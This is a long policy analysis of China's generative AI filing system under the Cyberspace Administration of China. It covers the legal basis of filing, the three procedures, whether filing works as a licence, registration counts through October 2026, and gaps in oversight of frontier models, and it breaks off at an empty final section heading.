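# China's filing system and standards for generative AI, and how far they can govern frontier models

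## The regulator, the rules and the meaning of filing

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Filing (备案, *beian*) means putting something on record with an authority, but in practice a company needs the CAC's acceptance before it can launch a public chatbot. The system grew out of the supervision of websites, news feeds and doctored video. Can a system built to supervise public online services also govern the most capable AI models?

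Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, argued in 2024 that if officials can decide which models go online, they have a strong tool for social control now and perhaps a formidable one against the dangers of advanced AI later. The history of the rules gives some reason to doubt the later use. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identified control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI regulation to date, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

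### The institutions

DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the CAC's rise from a small office, created inside the government's information department in May 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online news and propaganda. In August 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, put it in charge of internet content nationwide, including enforcement. That grant of power is a single sentence in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014). The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 then widened the CAC's remit, as did the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

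The CAC is also a Communist Party body. Since 2018 it has been directly under the Party's Central Committee, and under a second, Party name it is the office of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It can write binding rules, accept or refuse filings, and punish companies. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the national office mainly sets rules and leaves most enforcement to local branches of uneven competence. The national office handles the biggest cases itself, such as the one in which it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan.

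TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the documents the CAC uses to judge filings, but it cannot punish anyone. It formally belongs to the national standards administration, though Creemers counts it among the bodies directly under the CAC's authority. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. That spring TC260 also launched a working group on AI under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group's 89 member organisations include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

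The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, also answers to the CAC. It coordinates the response to cyber incidents and can lend the regulator technical expertise. In September 2025, it published a framework on AI risks jointly with TC260. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which has a separate line of authority, regulates telecommunications, co-signs the AI rules and can act against companies within its own field. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), can test models and help write industry standards, but has no regulatory power.

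### An older habit of filing

China required website owners to file two decades before it required anyone to file an algorithm. China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures* (2019) gives the English text of measures that the State Council adopted in 2000. Article 4 requires a permit for commercial websites and only a filing for non-commercial ones, and it prohibits running a site with neither.

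The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set out the detailed procedure five years later in its *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005), the measures on filing for non-commercial internet services. A provincial office has twenty working days to deal with an application. If the papers are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry; otherwise it must refuse and explain why. Chinese websites still carry the number at the foot of the page (China Daily's is 京ICP备13028878号-6).

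The CAC's first rule on algorithms sets out a nearly identical process. Article 25 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives officials thirty working days instead of twenty. They issue a number and publish an entry if the documents are complete, and otherwise refuse the filing and give reasons.

In a traditional filing, such as one for a website, the official checks that the papers are complete and has no mandate to judge the website's quality. Yet a website without a filing was unlawful, so filing has long been somewhere between giving notice and asking permission. Chinese lawyers have not settled where algorithm filing falls between the two, as Liu (2025) points out in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the difficulties of the algorithm filing duty.

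### Three rules and one filing duty

According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the move from filing websites to filing algorithms began with a non-binding policy document in 2021. Three binding rules followed within two years.

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. They mainly targeted systems that choose what people see or do online, such as personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and the software that dispatches delivery riders. But Article 2 also covers "generative or synthetic" algorithms, which it lists first. Article 24 requires providers to file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Officials now read this vague test to cover most generative AI open to the public. The provider must submit its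 name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

Article 24 requires providers to file within ten working days *after* the service starts. This was milder than the website rule it was modelled on, which required owners to file before opening. Bit Wise infers that the drafters intended a simple registration, not a permission to launch. Article 27 separately requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment under "relevant State regulations", without naming any.

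The provisions on deep synthesis came next, taking effect on 10 January 2023. They cover face-swapping and cloned voices, but they also cover what chatbots do. Article 23, in the China Law Translate version archived as AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), defines deep synthesis to include generating text, including question-and-answer dialogue. Article 19 repeats the filing duty for providers that meet the same test. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024), the article refers them back to the 2022 provisions for the procedure. The English translation omits this cross-reference.

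The deep synthesis rule extended the filing requirement to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Bit Wise reports that Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of a consumer app and website and once as the supplier of technology to business clients.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force from 15 August 2023, are what people usually mean by China's generative AI regulation. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, and do not cover research and development that never reaches the public. They add almost nothing on filing. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), repeats the test from 2022 and the duty to carry out a security assessment, and directs providers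 to file under the 2022 provisions, which it cites by name.

Under the written rules, a company files a large language model through a procedure that officials wrote for news feeds and modelled on the registration of hobby websites. In practice, the CAC now runs a second, stricter filing for generative AI services alongside the original algorithm filing, with rounds of consultation and testing for which Pi and colleagues could find no explicit legal basis. Of the 5,822 entries they counted in the register up to November 2025, 67.3% were generative AI services and another 20% were technical support for them.

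### Where the rules rank

All three are departmental rules, issued by individual ministries and agencies. They rank below, in descending order, the constitution, the laws of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and the administrative regulations of the State Council. Article 91 of the Legislation Law, as worded in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), requires such rules to concern the implementation of a law or of a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without grounds in one of these, a department may not add to anyone's obligations, reduce anyone's rights or increase its own powers. The State Council can change or annul a departmental rule that it finds inappropriate.

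This is why each of the three rules opens with a list of statutes. The Interim Measures cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. None of these laws was about AI in 2023, so the CAC had to base the duties it imposed on AI companies on statutes about networks, data and research.

The low rank also limits what the CAC could create by rule. Under Articles 14 to 17 of the licensing statute, in CECC's *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003), only laws, State Council regulations and decisions, and certain local legislation can create an administrative licence, so a ministry's rule cannot. The CAC could create a filing duty by rule, provided the statutes gave it grounds, but not a licence in the legal sense, however filing works in practice.

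Departmental rules also rank equally with one another, and where a matter falls within the authority of several departments, they must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. The CAC therefore cannot make rules alone on matters it shares with other departments. The draft of the 2022 provisions made it the sole administrator, as Graham Webster notes in the introduction to the translation by Toner and colleagues; the final text added MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures. Creemers, however, recalls years of turf conflict between the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security over data protection, during which few regulations were passed.

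There is also some doubt about whether the CAC can make departmental rules at all. DigiChina pointed out in 2022 that this power belonged to agencies of the State Council, that the CAC had formally left the State Council's system in 2018, and that the Personal Information Protection Law refers to the CAC's provisions where one would expect "departmental rules". The 2023 text of the Legislation Law probably eases this doubt, because Article 91 now extends the power to "bodies prescribed by law", and several statutes give the CAC duties. Ordinary ministries also signed all three AI rules, which eases the doubt further. Pi and colleagues treat the rules as binding within their field despite the rules' modest rank.

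### Safety, security and the frontier

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. In the English text of the Interim Measures, Article 3 balances development against "security", Article 17 requires "security assessments", and Article 13 requires providers to keep their services "safe". The Chinese text uses 安全 in all three articles. The English names of institutions and documents vary in the same way. TC260's 2025 framework is called the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, while SESEC calls the committee's new group the working group on AI Security.

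This matters because the two words have come to mean different things in English. People who work on "AI safety" usually worry about accidents and loss of control, while people who work on "AI security" worry about attackers and theft. The Chinese term covers both, as well as online content. Creemers explains that the Cybersecurity Law, which has 安全 in its name, confirmed the CAC as the main regulator of online content on the view that undesirable content is itself a key cybersecurity risk. A Chinese company that has passed a 安全 assessment may therefore have shown that its chatbot avoids forbidden political topics, protects personal data, or will not help anyone build a weapon, depending on what the assessment covers.

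A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was a frontier model at its release in January 2025 but no longer is. A frontier risk is a severe harm that stems from such advanced capability, such as a terrorist group using a model to learn how to make a biological weapon, or humans losing control of an AI system.

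A frontier evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. For example, a tester might give a model access to a replica of a company's network and measure how far it can break in unaided. Asking the same model for separatist slogans and counting its refusals measures only its output of prohibited content. A model could do very well on that test and still be dangerously good at hacking.

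How far filing already covers capability is debatable. Pi and colleagues describe the stricter filing as concerned with the "latent technical capability" of models, in contrast to the older algorithm filing, which looks at effects on users. The extra paperwork they list only weakly supports this. It consists of a service agreement, rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. These would mostly help an official judge what a model will say in public, and would reveal little about what it can do. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States.

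## How a model is filed, and whether filing is a licence

A company with a new AI product in China may have to go through three different procedures, which English-language reports tend to call "registration". The procedures it needs depend mainly on whose model it uses.

### Three procedures

Algorithm filing is the procedure from 2022. The company files entirely online, through a national portal, and describes one algorithm and the service that uses it. Pi and colleagues list what a filing contains. The company first identifies itself with a business licence, a letter of commitment, its website filing or permit, and identity papers for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm. It then explains the algorithm in a self-assessment report, for which the CAC supplies seven templates. Five are for older kinds of algorithm, such as those that rank results or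 schedule deliveries. The other two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve users directly and one for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Finally, the company describes the product, including where in the app users encounter the algorithm, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors.

The recommendation template focuses on bias, manipulation and users' control over what they see, while the generative templates focus more on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Even so, Bit Wise's sources described algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality.

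Generative AI service filing, which lawyers often call large-model filing, is much harder. It applies to companies that offer the public their own model, or one they have fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes) or run on their own servers. The company submits extra documents to the provincial branch of the CAC and lets officials try the model before launch. The national CAC then completes the filing.

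Application registration (登记, *dengji*) is for a product that sends requests, usually through an API, to a model someone else has already filed. The local office handles registration alone. A guide for foreign companies by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), describes it as a simplified route that depends on the underlying model's filing. Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, for example, built their Chinese in-car and customer assistants on ByteDance's models. Siemens took the harder route of filing its own model, Xiaoyu, and completed the filing in December 2025.

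| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis or generative services that meet the public-opinion test | Providers that offer the public their own, fine-tuned or self-hosted model | Companies whose product calls a filed model |
| What they submit | Identity papers, a description of the algorithm, a self-assessment on a CAC template, product details | A security self-assessment report, service agreement, annotation rules, keyword list, test questions and test accounts | A lighter file about the product; the model must already have a filing |
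| Who reviews it | The CAC, through its national portal | The provincial office, then the national CAC | The local office |
| Number issued | Filing number (备案号) for the algorithm | Filing number for the service | Launch number (上线编号) |

ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) lists three numbers for filed services that appear in the Chinese device records for recent iPhones. They include ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 for Alibaba's Qwen model and Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 for Apple Intelligence. Each number consists of a province, a product name in romanised Chinese, and digits that seem to begin with a date.

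Companies must also distinguish these procedures from the security assessment, which all three AI rules mention but do not explain. Jincheng Tongda & Neal trace it to separate CAC provisions for services with public-opinion attributes. Under those provisions, the provider assesses itself and, for a new service, generally submits its report before launch. Bit Wise dates this kind of assessment to 2018. In the summer of 2023, some lawyers called the new large-model filing "security assessment 2.0" because officials were using the older procedure while they worked out a new one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still listed the assessment as a separate duty in November 2026, so the newer filing has not clearly replaced it.

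### From first submission to public listing

A company that has just trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public cannot use application registration, because nobody has filed the model yet.

A company would typically start with algorithm filing. Some companies can stop there, but for a public chatbot the authorities will want a second filing too. Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on whether the company or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) starts the second filing. But the CAC now tells providers to file or register through their local cyberspace office, in its notice of filings for September and October 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

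The company attaches five documents. The security self-assessment report gives the results of the company's tests of its own service against TC260's safety standard. The service agreement sets out the terms for users. The annotation rules are instructions for the people who label training data, for example by marking answers the model should not give. The keyword list contains words and phrases for the service to block. The company uses the last document, a bank of test questions, to check what the model will answer and what it will refuse. A 2025 national standard sets detailed requirements, with numerical thresholds for the tests, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for this filing.

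So far the company has written the questions and marked the answers itself. To let officials check its work, it creates test accounts for the provincial office before the chatbot opens to the public. If officials dislike the results, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, until the CAC is satisfied. Bit Wise describes these steps based on interviews between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through them. The published rules do not mention test accounts or retuning.

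Some of the lawyers also said that the CAC had outsourced tests to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The CAC has not published the questions testers ask, either. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content safety would be the top priority.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were testing models' answers on political topics and on Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024). NBC Chicago's account of the same reporting adds that officials also reviewed training data and safety processes. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces the passage in which an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou describes an audit team coming to the office and sitting in the conference room. The company failed the first time and the reason "wasn't very clear", so staff asked peers at other firms what to change. It passed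 on the second attempt, after months of what the employee called guessing and adjusting.

This comes from one anonymous employee, but it matches what the lawyers said on the main point, that officials try the model and the company changes it until they are satisfied. The lawyers described user accounts set up for officials, though, while the employee described a visit. Procedures may have varied, since several of Bit Wise's sources said the process could differ between companies or from what it had been three months earlier. The unexplained failure is perhaps more important, because a company that does not know which answer offended has a good reason to block more than the rules require.

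Accounts also differ on what the provincial office does with its findings. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that they only forwarded documents to Beijing. Both may be true of different provinces. The last step is better documented. The CAC's notices list filings as completed at the national office and registrations as handled by local offices. The Sichuan office that handles the Chengdu company's filing can therefore delay it but cannot complete it.

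Once the national CAC accepts the filing, the service gets its number and joins the public list. It must then display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on its product page. Provincial offices announce new entries as they come, and the national office compiles them. When Bit Wise wrote, the national office had published only two compilations, in April and August 2024. Its two latest notices, from September and November 2026, each cover two months.

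A company must keep dealing with the CAC after its filing is accepted. Pi and colleagues say it must report changes to the filed information within ten working days, and Bit Wise describes continuing contact between officials and providers after launch, much as with older online platforms. A filing can also be limited to certain devices. The CAC accepted Apple Intelligence for use on phones in July 2026, but Apple needed a further step for tablets and laptops, which it completed in November according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Acceptance thus applies to stated uses and may not cover every product in which a company puts the model.

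### The official counts

By 31 October 2026, the CAC had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 applications or functions. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduces the preceding notice, which lists 1,112 filings and 731 registrations as of 31 August. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the regulator's figures for the end of 2025. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) takes the earliest figures from a CAC report.

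| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| August 2024 | 188 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

(The figures for June 2026 and for registrations in December 2024 come from subtracting later additions from later totals.)

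These are counts of services, not of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out, and one company can have several entries. The algorithm register is separate and much longer. Pi and colleagues found 3,787 organisations in it, three-quarters of them with only one entry.

The CAC is completing more filings each month. It completed 446 in 2025, about 37 a month, and 497 in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month. In September and October it completed 133, or roughly three every working day. It seems unlikely that one national team could put that many chatbots through repeated rounds of close questioning. Provincial offices or outside testers probably do much of the work, unless the testing is now much lighter than the Hangzhou employee described.

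The counts are weak evidence of how hard it is to pass, because the government publishes only successes. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them had filed. But Bit Wise warns against treating the rest as failures, since academic institutes had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online.

There are also signs that filing is getting simpler. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and cut companies' costs. The clearest change since then is the growth of application registration, which lets a company skip the full filing if it only builds on someone else's model. Local offices registered about 105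 applications up to the end of 2024, 330 in 2025 and 520 in the first ten months of 2026, when registrations outnumbered new filings for the first time. The procedure a product faces therefore depends on whose model it uses, which is a crude measure of risk. A company that trains a small model for a narrow purpose and offers it to the public still has to complete the full filing, while an app with millions of users may need only to register if it runs on another company's model.

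Little information about the testing itself has come out since 2024. In December 2025, Pi and colleagues still could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, and were unsure whether officials can check everything companies submit.

### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy read the filing system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, sees it as registration. In a passage from *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), quoted by Bit Wise, she reports that lawyers have observed many AI firms now only registering their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence before launch. This fits her wider argument that China's AI rules do little to protect the public and serve in large part to inform and coordinate the industry.

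Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the filing process closer to licensing. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, he writes that regulators withheld formal acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security. Sheehan and Du (2022) had described the original algorithm register as a mandatory registration system, which it was under the written rules. His description changed because of how officials handled generative AI.

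The CAC cannot create a formal licence by departmental rule, so the dispute is about how filing works in practice. A procedure works like a licence if a company must wait for an official's acceptance before it starts, and if the official can withhold acceptance because of the product itself, even when the paperwork is complete.

One of Bit Wise's lawyers remarked that it is not really possible to fail the filing. A company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. On Zhang's reading, that should not happen, because the 2022 provisions require officials to accept an algorithm filing within thirty working days if its papers are complete, and provide for refusal only if they are not.

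Apple came close to this position. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Alibaba to bring AI features to Chinese iPhones. That June, The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war* relayed a Financial Times report that the companies' applications had stalled at the CAC. Two people familiar with the matter attributed the delay to tension between China and the United States. Nobody reported a refusal, and the CAC completed the filing on 8 July 2026. Business Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026) reported that the service had been "registered".

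The cause of the delay is less certain than the delay itself, because the trade-politics explanation comes from two unnamed people. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* also shows that Apple's service appeared in a notice with six other phone makers' on-device services, including those of Huawei and Xiaomi, so the CAC may partly have been working out how to treat AI that runs on the phone. Neither explanation supports reading filing as mere registration, since officials would have been waiting on trade politics or on a policy for a new kind of product rather than checking that Apple had filled in its forms.

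Filing is in one way worse for a company than licensing. A formal licensing system would normally give the company a deadline and a written refusal it could challenge. A company whose filing has stalled has no decision to contest and may not know what to change.

Read literally, the rules seem to let the Chengdu company open its chatbot on Monday and file a week later, since the ten working days for filing run from the start of the service. The company should still submit its security self-assessment before launch, but the text does not require it to wait for an answer.

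In practice, officials treat filing much like a licence. Pi and colleagues describe it as a condition of market access and say that deploying a model without a filing number is illegal, with consequences starting at a blocked launch or forced takedown. Some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before listing a new app. In 2025 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, and Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that its first phase targeted models without a filing.

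On its own, the launch-first case is weaker evidence for a licence than it looks, because it shows only that companies must wait. Owners of hobby websites have also had to file before opening since 2000, and their process remained a filing because officials checked only the papers. The stalled filing shows that officials use discretion. Together, the two cases support Sheehan's reading for any company that offers the public its own model.

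The Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau, which inspected filed and registered services during 2026, has since used similar language. In a statement of 6 December, reported in ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the bureau said that filing is an admission procedure (准入程序) and not proof of safety. The bureau does not run the filing system, and it was advising companies, not interpreting the law. Still, the word "admission" suggests that filing does more than record who is operating.

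The same statement shows how incomplete the control is. Many companies still believed that if the underlying model had a filing, they could release a product built on it to the public without registering the product themselves. The bureau listed services that should have filed but had not among the most common failings. This non-compliance doesn't make filing any less of a licence, but it does mean that the CAC doesn't examine every chatbot in China before anyone can use it.

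Zhang's reading holds up better for application registration. Pi and colleagues describe that procedure as mainly record-keeping, with no substantive approval beforehand, and local offices carry it out, which is close to what her lawyers described. Her view of the rules as industrial policy also has support. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, and other local governments have similar schemes. These subsidies make sense if officials want companies to come forward and grow, but they don't help a company whose filing has stalled.

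The CAC keeps such a company from offering its model to the Chinese public, but the company can go on training the model while it waits. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might focus more on products for business customers, which face lower hurdles, or launch abroad first while they waited for a result in China.

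## Which systems must file and which fall outside

A company must file a generative AI service if it offers the service to the public in mainland China and the service has "public opinion properties" or "the capacity for social mobilization". Both conditions concern the audience, and neither depends on how capable the model is.

### The test

The phrase is older than the generative AI rules. It comes from CAC regulations of November 2018 on security assessments for online services, which Rogier Creemers translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, streaming, mini-apps and similar services. It also covers any other service that lets people express public opinion or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities". China Media Project described the target as any service that might affect the news cycle, set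 the public agenda or support collective action.

This definition fits social media well but chatbots rather badly, because people talk to a chatbot in private and don't publish anything to one another. A chatbot is arguably still covered, either because it can push millions of users in the same direction or because it falls under "information sharing", which is on the list. The 2018 text doesn't settle whether chatbots are covered, and the later AI rules reuse the phrase without defining it. Those rules also set no minimum number of users and exempt no type of product, so the maker of a recipe generator cannot tell from the rules alone whether it must file.

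According to Pi and colleagues, officials read the test broadly enough to cover image generators and APIs that users can access, even if the developer is foreign. This breadth is odd because the filing requirements were narrowed during drafting. The draft Interim Measures of April 2023 would have required a security assessment and an algorithm filing for every generative AI product offered to the public, but the final version, as Pekingnology pointed out, limited both duties to services that meet the test. If nearly every public service meets it, the limit has had little effect.

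This test is flexible enough that it could probably cover new kinds of product, but it would be much harder to apply to a model with no audience, however dangerous the model might be.

### A duty on services, not models

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering a service to the mainland public (AGORA translation). The draft had no such exclusion. A side-by-side comparison by the law firm Han Kun shows that the draft also named research and development in its statement of scope, and that the final text dropped the reference from that statement. Three of the firm's lawyers, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), credited the change to public comments and wrote that it greatly reduced the compliance burden on model development and reassured companies that wanted to use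 AI for their own work.

The rules cover some aspects of development. Once a company offers a public service, Article 7 requires it to use lawfully sourced data for pre-training and fine-tuning, and to respect intellectual property and personal information. Guangzhou's official filing guide also calls for two sets of test accounts, one with the company's added moderation and one without, so testers can see how the model behaves with less filtering. But the company provides those accounts only when it applies to file.

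A frontier risk can arise well before a model is released to the public. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and opens a chatbot to the public in September. In the meantime, its engineers may let the model write code and run experiments on the company's computers, and a thief may copy the weights (the trained parameters that make up the model). If the model can help someone build a weapon, that danger exists from March. In *China's AI Landscape*, a study of the public registers for ChinaTalk, Qian reports that developers must finish a model before they submit it and that review then usually takes two to five months. Any dangerous capability will therefore exist before filing officials first see the model.

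### Six cases

A public chatbot is the easiest case, since officials treat it as meeting the test in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. Specialised public tools, such as coding assistants, are less certain. The draft's definition of generative AI included code. The final text lists only text, images, audio and video, but "other content" should still cover code. On a literal reading of the test, a coding assistant has very little power to mobilise society. Officials read the test so broadly that the company would probably have to file anyway, but the reason would be that the tool is public, not that it might help a hacker.

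An API sold to businesses usually falls within the rules as well. Article 22's definition of providers includes those who supply generative AI through programmable interfaces (Han Kun, 2023). The deep synthesis rule also places a duty on technical supporters, which supports the same reading. Developers have a commercial reason to file too, because customers with public products can use application registration only if the underlying model has been filed.

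The developer's position is less clear if it sells access only to a bank, which uses the model to summarise its own documents. The bank falls under the exclusion because it uses AI internally. The developer's duty to file depends on whether a business customer counts as "the public", a term the Interim Measures do not define. A negotiated contract with one bank does not look public, unlike an API that anyone can sign up for online. The deep synthesis rule might still require the developer to file its algorithm as a technical supporter, but that duty is modelled on the one for providers that meet the public-opinion test, which the bank's internal tool hardly meets.

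Under Article 2, a model used only within the organization that developed it is outside the filing system. Qian likewise places internal corporate use and non-public research, including military research, outside the registers. The boundary of internal use is harder to determine. Peking University's registration form for campus models records whether the users are only the developers, one department, the whole university or the public, and whether the base model has a filing. A chatbot for every student on campus is probably still internal, but the Interim Measures don't set a number of users above which a service counts as public.

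Other rules may apply to internal models. In March 2026 several agencies issued measures on ethics review, summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review the work, with outside experts for certain high-risk activities. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* lists highly autonomous decision-making among the technologies that need expert review. Because the duty depends on the activity, it could cover a model that the public never uses. But committees and experts would carry out the review, and the CAC would not test the model before the developer used it. Geopolitechs adds that companies must submit proof of the review when they file an algorithm, but a developer with no public service has no reason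 to file one.

The filing requirement is least settled for models whose weights are posted for download, and Chinese developers now release some of their best models this way. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights eleven days later (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). On 13 August, DeepSeek launched the official version of its open V4 Pro, and Alibaba released the weights of a flagship Qwen3.8 model (Lv, 2026, *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*).

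The Interim Measures have no article on publishing weights. The natural reading is that a developer who only posts weights isn't providing a service, because whoever runs the model generates the content. Moonshot also uploaded its weights to Hugging Face, an American platform, so it is harder to argue that the upload served the mainland public. However, Article 22 covers services provided through interfaces "and other means", and a developer whose free weights power another company's chatbot might count as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rule. Most leading developers also run public chatbots, so the CAC already deals with them as providers, but that doesn't give it a clear point in the procedure to examine weights before release.

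A company that downloads a model and uses it to serve the Chinese public has a clearer duty to file, but it may be unclear which procedure applies. A self-hosted model normally needs the full filing. However, Qian groups unmodified open models that companies install locally with products that use an API, and classes both as deployments. Guangzhou's guide also opens registration to products that directly call a filed model through an API "or other means". An exact copy of a filed model might therefore qualify for registration, the lighter procedure. Someone who runs the same copy at home for private use has no filing duty.

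Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government could certainly stop open-weight releases, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the recent ones. He adds that Chinese regulation is unusually well developed for AI services hosted in China. The absence of a filing duty for weights therefore looks more like a policy choice than a lack of power. Scholars have proposed stricter review for the most capable open models, but Cheung and Wang found that none of these proposals had entered legislation by August 2026.

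A service offered only abroad falls outside the Interim Measures, which protect the public in mainland China. Article 20 allows the CAC to have other bodies block a foreign service that reaches mainland users. The deep synthesis rule, however, applies in the official Chinese text of its Article 2 to anyone who uses the technology within China to provide internet information services, wherever the users are. A company that serves only Brazilian customers from servers in Hangzhou could arguably come under it. Qian treats overseas operations as outside the registers, which suggests that officials don't apply this reading. A Chinese company could therefore sell a frontier model around the world without ever filing it at home, despite the risks of misuse.

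The remaining case is a major new version of a filed model. The ten-day duty to report changes covers only the information on file, and a new version may leave much of that unchanged, including the service's name, purpose and users.

The 2018 regulations separately require a provider to carry out a new security assessment, and submit the report before launch, if new technology causes a "major change" in the service's public-opinion properties or mobilisation capacity. The provider must also reassess within 30 working days if a marked growth in users has the same effect, if the spread of harmful information shows that its safeguards are failing, or if officials tell it to in writing. The regulations do not define "major". They also tie the change to public opinion, so a version that can talk to users in group chats might need a new assessment, while one that is far better at breaking into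 computer networks might not.

### What the registers show about new versions

Qian's study gives some idea of how companies handle updates in practice. It draws on more than 6,000 records published by the CAC up to November 2025. Qian used two of the CAC's sets of records and left out the one that mostly covers recommendation algorithms. The set for generative AI services shows which public models companies have developed and which products they have built on existing models. The deep synthesis set, which Qian used to study the major developers, shows the specific functions companies have filed, such as generating text or video.

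Both sets of filings mostly list families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, come under a single entry called "DeepSeek". Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi also have one entry each in Qian's count of models, although both companies released several new versions in 2025. Developers were supposed to report updates under the deep synthesis filing, but only a few refiled, and they did so between 2022 and 2023. In a separate study of the algorithm register, Pi and colleagues found only two entries for DeepSeek. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released R1.

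Officials may know more than the CAC's public records show. DeepSeek could have reported R1 as a change to its existing filing, and officials could have tested it, without creating a new public entry. The published fields for an algorithm are its name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number, and none of these has to change when a company replaces the model behind the product. Qian's finding therefore shows that outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined only the first version or later ones too.

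DeepSeek's 2025 releases still give reason to doubt that every version gets a full review. The company released R1, V3.1 and V3.2 that year, and if each had gone through two to five months of review before launch, it would have spent much of the year waiting. A lighter check for updates seems more likely, though Qian's records cannot confirm one. Such a check would be a serious weakness for frontier risks, because new dangerous capabilities would normally appear in new versions.

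### Reassessment by number of users

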